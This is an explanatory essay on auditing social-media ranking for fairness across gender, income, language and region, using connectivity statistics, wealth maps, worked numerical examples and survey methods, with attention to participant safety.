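X now tells some users about restrictions that platforms have often kept hidden. Its August 2026 code release came with a tool for checking one's own account. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, X wanted people to be able to check whether it was limiting their reach and whether its system was fair. Information about individual accounts adds to the published code, which can't show on its own whose posts lose reach.

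Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X applied any labels to their account or posts during the past calendar month. Some of these labels can limit visibility. The download is on a page called "Under the Hood" in the app's settings. The threshold excludes people who post rarely, including anyone who has nearly stopped posting because nobody sees their posts.

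A file without labels also doesn't prove that X ranked someone's posts normally. A post can get a low score because the ranking model predicts little engagement. According to an unconfirmed reading of the code in an independent blog post, *Demoted, but not labelled*, the software can also give a reply a ranking score of zero and save that score even if the account is exempt from the corresponding label. The exempt user's file would then contain no trace of the demotion.

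One user's file can't show whether X treats groups fairly. To compare groups, auditors could ask women and men, or speakers of different languages, to donate their files. If X had labelled 10% of men and 15% of women, about 680 files from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who suspect a restriction would be more likely to volunteer, so auditors should recruit participants before those people have looked at their files. Donors could also supply their labelled posts that are still online, and reviewers who don't know the posters' gender could judge whether each post deserved its label.

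## Income, language and region where connectivity is low

X's download leaves out people who rarely post, but in many countries a larger group has no account. About 2 billion people were offline in 2026, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Internet use was 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones; 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural ones; and 79% among men and 74% among women. More than 95% of people aged 10 and over owned a mobile phone in high-income countries, compared with 57% in low-income countries. The latest ownership figures by sex, from ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025), are 87% for males and 78% for females.

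The worldwide gap between men and women is small partly because it includes regions where nearly everyone is online. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade association, covers adults in low- and middle-income countries:

| Region, 2025 | Women who use mobile internet | Gender gap in use | Women who own a phone | Gender gap in ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
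| Sub-Saharan Africa | 35% | 26% | 72% | 10% |
| South Asia | 51% | 25% | 76% | 15% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 56% | 15% | 81% | 8% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 77% | 1% | 85% | 0% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 79% | 3% | 92% | 2% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 87% | 4% | 94% | 1% |

These gaps are relative to men's rate of use. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, 74% of men and 65% of women across all the countries use mobile internet, which makes women 12% less likely than men to use it. The gap is 34% in rural Sub-Saharan Africa and 21% in the region's cities, according to ITWeb.

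An auditor who uses GSMA's figures as a baseline should allow for errors in them. GSMA interviewed about 16,000 people in 14 countries, or roughly 1,150 per country, and modelled the figures for other countries. If half the interviews in a country were with women, the margin of error on the share of women online there would be at least 4 percentage points either way.

### How a 10% gap becomes a 78% gap

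Suppose that a district has 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| | Women | Men | Ratio of women's rate to men's at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Online | 300 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Have their own account | 150 | 400 | 0.63 |
| Post | 30 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Average views per poster | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Total views | 2,700 | 12,000 | |

An audit of the ranking would compare the people who post and find that women get 10% fewer views. Per resident, women get 2.7 views and men get 12, which is 78% fewer:

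$$\frac{2.7}{12}=0.225=0.60\times0.625\times0.667\times0.90$$

If the platform gave women who post as many views as men who post, the gap per resident would fall only from 78% to 75%. If women online were as likely as men online to have their own accounts, the gap would fall to 64%, even with the ranking unchanged. These numbers are invented, but the first ratio is not extreme. The equivalent figure in rural Sub-Saharan Africa is 0.66.

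Platforms don't set the price of phones, but they do influence the later steps. An app that uses a lot of data, has no menus in the local language or does little about harassment will discourage some women from opening an account or posting. The steps also affect each other. If women are somewhat more likely to read posts by other women, having only 150 women among 550 account holders will reduce the number of views that women's posts get.

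The 10% figure may be misleading, because the 30 women are a much more select group than the 120 men. They are probably better educated and better off than the average woman in the district, and perhaps than the average man who posts. If those advantages help them find readers, men with the same advantages would get more than 100 views, and the ranking would be treating women worse than the audit suggests.

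### Estimating income from satellite images and phone networks

Measuring the same chain for poor and rich users is harder, because almost no audits have data on users' incomes. Many poor countries also lack recent income figures for small areas. Auditors could instead use a wealth map, which estimates how well off people are in each small square of a country.

Chi, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, built the best-known wealth map from face-to-face surveys of 1.46 million households in 56 countries. The surveys asked 15 questions about possessions and housing, such as whether the home had electricity and what its floor was made of. The survey organisers combined each household's answers into a wealth score, and Chi and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 66,819 villages or neighbourhoods. They linked each one to 112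 measurements taken from satellite images, maps and phone networks. They then trained a machine-learning model to estimate wealth from these measurements and applied it to every populated 2.4-kilometre-wide square in 135 countries.

The map's accuracy varies between countries. In Togo, its estimates explained 76% of the variation in wealth between squares in a separate government survey, compared with 50% in Nigeria. For larger areas, the figures were 84% and 71%. The measurements date mainly from 2018, and some of the household surveys are much older, so the map can be out of date for places that have since become richer or poorer.

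Sartirano, Kalimeri and colleagues (2023), in *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data*, tested the map in Indonesia, where the survey used to train it was from 2002. The map's ranking of districts correlated at 0.75 with a ranking from a 2020 household survey. Even with this correlation, they estimated that using the map instead of that survey to target a welfare programme would have wrongly excluded about a third of eligible people. An auditor using the map to sort districts into "poor" and "not poor" would make similar mistakes.

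*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found that these maps separate rich from poor less well within cities or within the countryside than across a whole country. Where poverty is mostly rural, they also rank urban areas too low relative to rural ones. An audit that uses the maps could therefore mistake a difference between town and country for one between rich and poor.

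Audits of Facebook have a further problem, because some of the map's measurements come from Facebook. The company, which employed two of the map's four creators, supplied figures on the mobile towers, Wi-Fi points and types of phone that its users connect with. Five of the model's ten most important inputs measured connectivity. A place with little Facebook activity may therefore look poorer on the map than it is. If an auditor found that places the map shows as poor were less active on Facebook, that link would result partly from how the map was made.

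### Why the people online are richer than their village

Even a perfect map would mislabel many users, because it gives the average for everyone in a square, and the people online are not average. Suppose that 75% of better-off people and 10% of poor people are online, and that better-off users average 100 views and poor users 50:

| | Square the map labels "poor" | Square the map labels "better-off" |
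|---|---|---|
| Poor residents | 800 | 200 |
| Better-off residents | 200 | 800 |
| Poor residents online | 80 | 20 |
| Better-off residents online | 150 | 600 |
| Average views per user | 83 | 98 |

The map labels both squares correctly, but almost two-thirds of the users in the "poor" square are better off, so the auditor would report a gap of 16 views when the real gap is 50. Wrong gender labels shrink the measured gap in the same way, but this error gets worse as fewer poor people are online. Chi and colleagues checked their map against households in general, so their accuracy figures don't cover it.

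A map of average wealth by area is safer for testing whether posts from poor areas get fewer views than for testing whether poor people get fewer views. The second test requires information about each person, such as answers to a few survey questions about their home.

### Locating users on mobile networks

To use a wealth map, an auditor has to know which square of the map each user lives in. Few people attach coordinates to their posts, and the location on a profile may be a joke, a home town or just a country. Auditors who run a panel or collect donated records may also have the IP address each person connected from, which they can look up in a commercial database to estimate a location.

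Looking up a user's location from their internet address works poorly for phones. Mobile operators share public addresses among many customers and often route traffic through equipment in a few large cities. A location database then gives the location of the equipment, so a user in a distant village can appear to be in the capital. People who use a virtual private network to get around a government block can appear to be in another country.

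Suppose that an audit covers 1,000 rural and 1,000 urban users, and that 50% of the urban users and 40% of the rural users reach at least 100 readers. The lookup places 700 of the rural users, all on mobile networks, in the capital. The other 300 have fixed connections and are better off, and 47% of them reach 100 readers, compared with 37% of the 700. The auditor would then find:

| | Actual | According to the lookup |
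|---|---|---|
| Rural users who reach 100 readers | 40% | 47% |
| Urban users who reach 100 readers | 50% | 45% |

The gap has reversed because the lookup works only for the rural users who most resemble urban ones. Asking people which district they live in avoids the error but requires contacting them. It also doesn't reveal the location the platform assigns to them, which may determine the posts they see.

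### Who is behind an account

An account may not correspond to one person, or to the person named on it. GSMA's *Methodology The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) counts someone as a mobile internet user if they have gone online on any mobile phone in the past three months, including someone else's. This is a sensible measure of access, but it can make women's position on social platforms look better than it is.

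In Pakistan, 53% of women and 58% of men used mobile internet in 2025, according to Business Recorder's report on the GSMA figures. The gender gap fell from 25% to 8% in a year. But 28% of the women who went online relied entirely on someone else's phone, compared with 4% of the men. Multiplying these figures shows that 38% of all women and 56% of all men went online at least partly on their own phone, a relative gap of about 31%.

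A woman who borrows her brother's phone may have her own account on it, use his account, or only watch. If she uses his account, the platform adds her viewing to his history, and an auditor counts any post she writes as a man's. Asking her brother his gender doesn't correct this, because his answer, though accurate, doesn't show that she also uses the account.

Other women have accounts but conceal who they are to avoid harassment or family disapproval. Some use a nickname, a picture of a flower or a man's name. Software that infers gender from names then leaves them out or labels them as men. In the example district, suppose that 10 of the 30 women who post use men's names and average 60 views because they have few followers. If all 30 women average 90, the other 20 must average 105. An auditor who goes by names would count those 10 women as men, find 20 women averaging 105 views and 130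 men averaging 97, and wrongly conclude that women got slightly more views than men.

Auditors can find out how common these practices are only by asking people, preferably in private. They can use the answers to estimate how wrong the labels could be, even if the answers don't identify which accounts belong to women.

### Identifying the language of a post

Language is visible in the post itself, so it seems easier to audit. Software identifies it by comparing a text's letters and words with samples of known languages. This works well for a long paragraph of standard French, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have too few samples. Videos are harder still because the software must first recognise the speech, so students in the Kyrgyzstan audit had to label every video themselves.

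Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Most language-detection programs give each post a single label, so a post that is half Kiswahili and half English may count as either, depending on which words are most distinctive. If English hashtags help a post spread, counting mixed posts as English will make posts in Kiswahili look less visible than they are.

Borrowed scripts cause a similar error. Hindi, Tamil and Arabic speakers often type in Latin letters, and software trained on the usual script may not recognise the language. Suppose speakers of one language write 400 posts in its own script, averaging 50 views, and 600 in Latin letters, averaging 80. Posts in English also average 80 views. The language's true average is 68, or 15% below English. If the software recognises 95% of the posts in the language's own script but only 20% of those in Latin letters, the posts it finds will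 average 57 views, and the shortfall will appear to be about 28% because most of the more widely viewed posts are missing.

An auditor can reduce these errors by allowing a "mixed" label, recording the script separately and having speakers check a sample of posts, including posts the software labelled as another language. But people don't always post in the language they speak at home. A comparison of posts by language will miss someone who speaks Quechua at home but posts only in Spanish, perhaps because Spanish posts reach more people. The pressure to switch languages is part of the disparity, and auditors would need to survey speakers to measure it.

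### Estimating access from advertising tools

Almost everywhere, platforms let advertisers see roughly how many users match an audience, such as women aged 18 and over in Kenya, before buying an ad. Researchers use these estimates to track gender gaps in access. They divide the estimated numbers of women and men by the corresponding populations and compare the two rates. In a 2018 article in the ITU's journal, cited by Chi and colleagues, Ingmar Weber, Ridhi Kashyap and Emilio Zagheni proposed using such estimates to improve development statistics. The method is cheap and fast, and it covers countries with no recent survey.

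Across countries, Facebook's ratio of women to men correlates strongly with official statistics on internet use. That makes it useful for ranking countries, but the size of the gap can still differ between the two sources. Suppose surveys in three countries show that women are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 times as likely as men to be online, and the ratios from Facebook's advertising data are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. The two sets correlate almost perfectly, but in the third country the advertising data show a gap of 70% instead of 40%.

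Researchers can correct for this with a regression. They estimate how the two ratios are related in countries that have both, then predict the survey figure where only the advertising data exist. The prediction assumes the relationship is the same in both sets of countries. It is least reliable in countries where women share phones or hide their gender unusually often, which may also be where surveys are most needed.

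For an audit of visibility, the mismatch can be useful. In the example district, a survey would find 300 women and 500 men online, a ratio of 0.60. If everyone stated their gender correctly, the advertising tool would count 150 women's accounts and 400 men's, a ratio of 0.38. Both ratios are correct because they measure different steps, and dividing the second by the first shows how much further women fall behind men between going online and having an account. Real counts are less reliable because platforms round them, include some duplicate and fake accounts, and can change how they calculate them without notice. They also count people who can see ads, so they don't measure who posts or who gets read.

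### How few audits exist

Auditors have done little work in the places where these problems are worst. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Of these audits, 100 included data from the United States, two from Nigeria, two from Pakistan, one from Kenya and one from Ethiopia, although another 44 covered a mixture of countries that the review did not break down.

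English was the language of 132 audits. Three covered Arabic and one covered Amharic, the most common language of government in Ethiopia. None covered Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Of the 46 audits that compared groups of people, 38 examined gender and five examined socio-economic status. Search tools were the most common subject, with 78 audits, while only five covered TikTok.

Urman and colleagues searched one database using English terms, so they may have missed work published locally. They also ran a smaller search in six other languages, including Spanish, Russian and Mandarin, and found no further audits that had collected data. They also explain why results from the United States may not apply elsewhere. Even if a platform runs the same software everywhere, the posts it can choose from differ between countries and languages, so its results will too.

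The count is lower still for AI systems of all kinds in poorer regions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked for published audits and assessments by outsiders of systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, and ten to fifteen by a stricter definition. The examples they describe include a hospital system in Brazil and face recognition in India, but no social platform. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. (The paper also says that 84% of platform audits used Western samples, citing Urman and colleagues, but they were quoting that figure from a study of a computing conference.)

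Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that funders should make independent evaluation a condition of their money. Both work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they also give examples of the obstacles. These include two audits that Eticas completed but that have never been released, and a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana that Amnesty International tried to audit but could not get access to. They think the main shortage is funding, and that auditors would appear if someone paid for the work. Platform auditors would still have trouble getting data, since European law gives researchers no right to data for a study of Kenya or Pakistan alone.

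### Starting from households

Auditors can avoid many of these inferences by sampling people instead of accounts. In a household survey, interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask each adult about phones, internet use, accounts and posting, along with income, language and gender. They then ask those with accounts for permission to link their answers to their public posts or to a copy of their platform data. This is the only method described here that includes people who are offline and covers every step from phone access to visibility on the platform.

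The early steps can be measured with relatively few interviews because the differences are large. In the example district, interviewing about 130 women and 130 men would give an 80% chance of detecting each of the gaps in being online, having an account and posting. A real study might need two or three times as many interviews, because surveys usually cover several households in each village and those households tend to give similar answers.

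The last step, measuring the ranking gap, requires far more interviews. Only 3% of the women in the district post, so interviewers would have to find about 6,700 women to get 200 who do. With 200 women and 200 men who post, and views that vary as much between people as in the LinkedIn example, the auditor could detect a gap if men got 1.4 times as many views as women. Detecting the actual 10% gap would take about 2,030 posters of each gender, which means interviewing about 68,000 women. GSMA's survey of 14 countries included 16,000 interviews in all. It makes more sense to use a modest household survey for the first three steps, look for the ranking gap in a larger sample of accounts, and use the survey to check how reliable those accounts' gender labels are.

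Interviewing people by phone costs less than visiting them. *Can phone surveys be representative in low- and middle-income countries?* compared a large phone survey in Myanmar with earlier household surveys. After weighting, most of the housing figures were close to those from the earlier surveys, including some that the weighting had not used. If anything, the phone survey over-represented poorer households. This is encouraging for estimates of income, but an auditor also needs to know which member of the household answered, because a sample can have the right mix of floors and water supplies and still leave out women who have no phone.

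### Local knowledge and honest ranges

People who speak the language can label what software can't. Having two people label each of the 10,741 videos from the Kyrgyzstan audit, so that they could check each other, would take about 360 hours in total at one minute per label. Auditors should pay for that time and report how often the labellers disagreed, since frequent disagreement may mean that the categories don't suit the language.

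Local people can also help to choose the question. Escher and colleagues began with parents' worries about Russian, which an auditor working from American categories would probably not have thought to test. The researchers concluded that they couldn't interpret their results from Algeria without knowing what concerned people there. They also warn against research in which foreign academics use local people only as data collectors or translators and never report back. Results from different places become harder to compare when each community chooses its own question, so an auditor can ask a few standard questions everywhere and add the local ones.

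Where uncertainty remains, the auditor can report a range. Suppose a survey in the example district finds that women sometimes post from 12 of the men's accounts (10%), but doesn't show how often. If none of the 1,200 views on those accounts went to women's posts, women get 78% fewer views per resident than men. If all of them did, women get 64% fewer. Women are much less visible in either case. The 10% gap between posters is less certain, because a few women using men's names were enough to reverse it.

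### Risks to the people who take part

These methods can put participants in danger. A woman may have an account that her family doesn't know about, and an interviewer who asks about it in front of her husband could expose her to violence. Interviewers should speak to women alone, which in many places only female interviewers can do. A file that links names, incomes and accounts would also help a government looking for critics. The auditor should store names separately from answers, delete the link as soon as possible, and not collect account names if the survey answers are enough.

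Shared phones complicate consent. If a man donates his viewing history or installs a recording program, he may also hand over the activity of his wife and children, who haven't agreed. An auditor can ask each person who uses the phone to consent, but a wife may not feel free to refuse once her husband has said yes. The auditor could protect the others by recording only a separate account, made for the study and used by one person, but the recommendations would no longer reflect how the family uses the phone.

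Participants may also pay for the research without realising it. According to ITU, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, compared with 1.2% worldwide. Subscribers in low-income countries use an average of 3.4 gigabytes a month, so a program that uploaded one gigabyte of screen recordings would use nearly a third of that. The auditor should pay for the data in advance. Otherwise the poorest participants, who were the hardest to find, are likely to drop out first.
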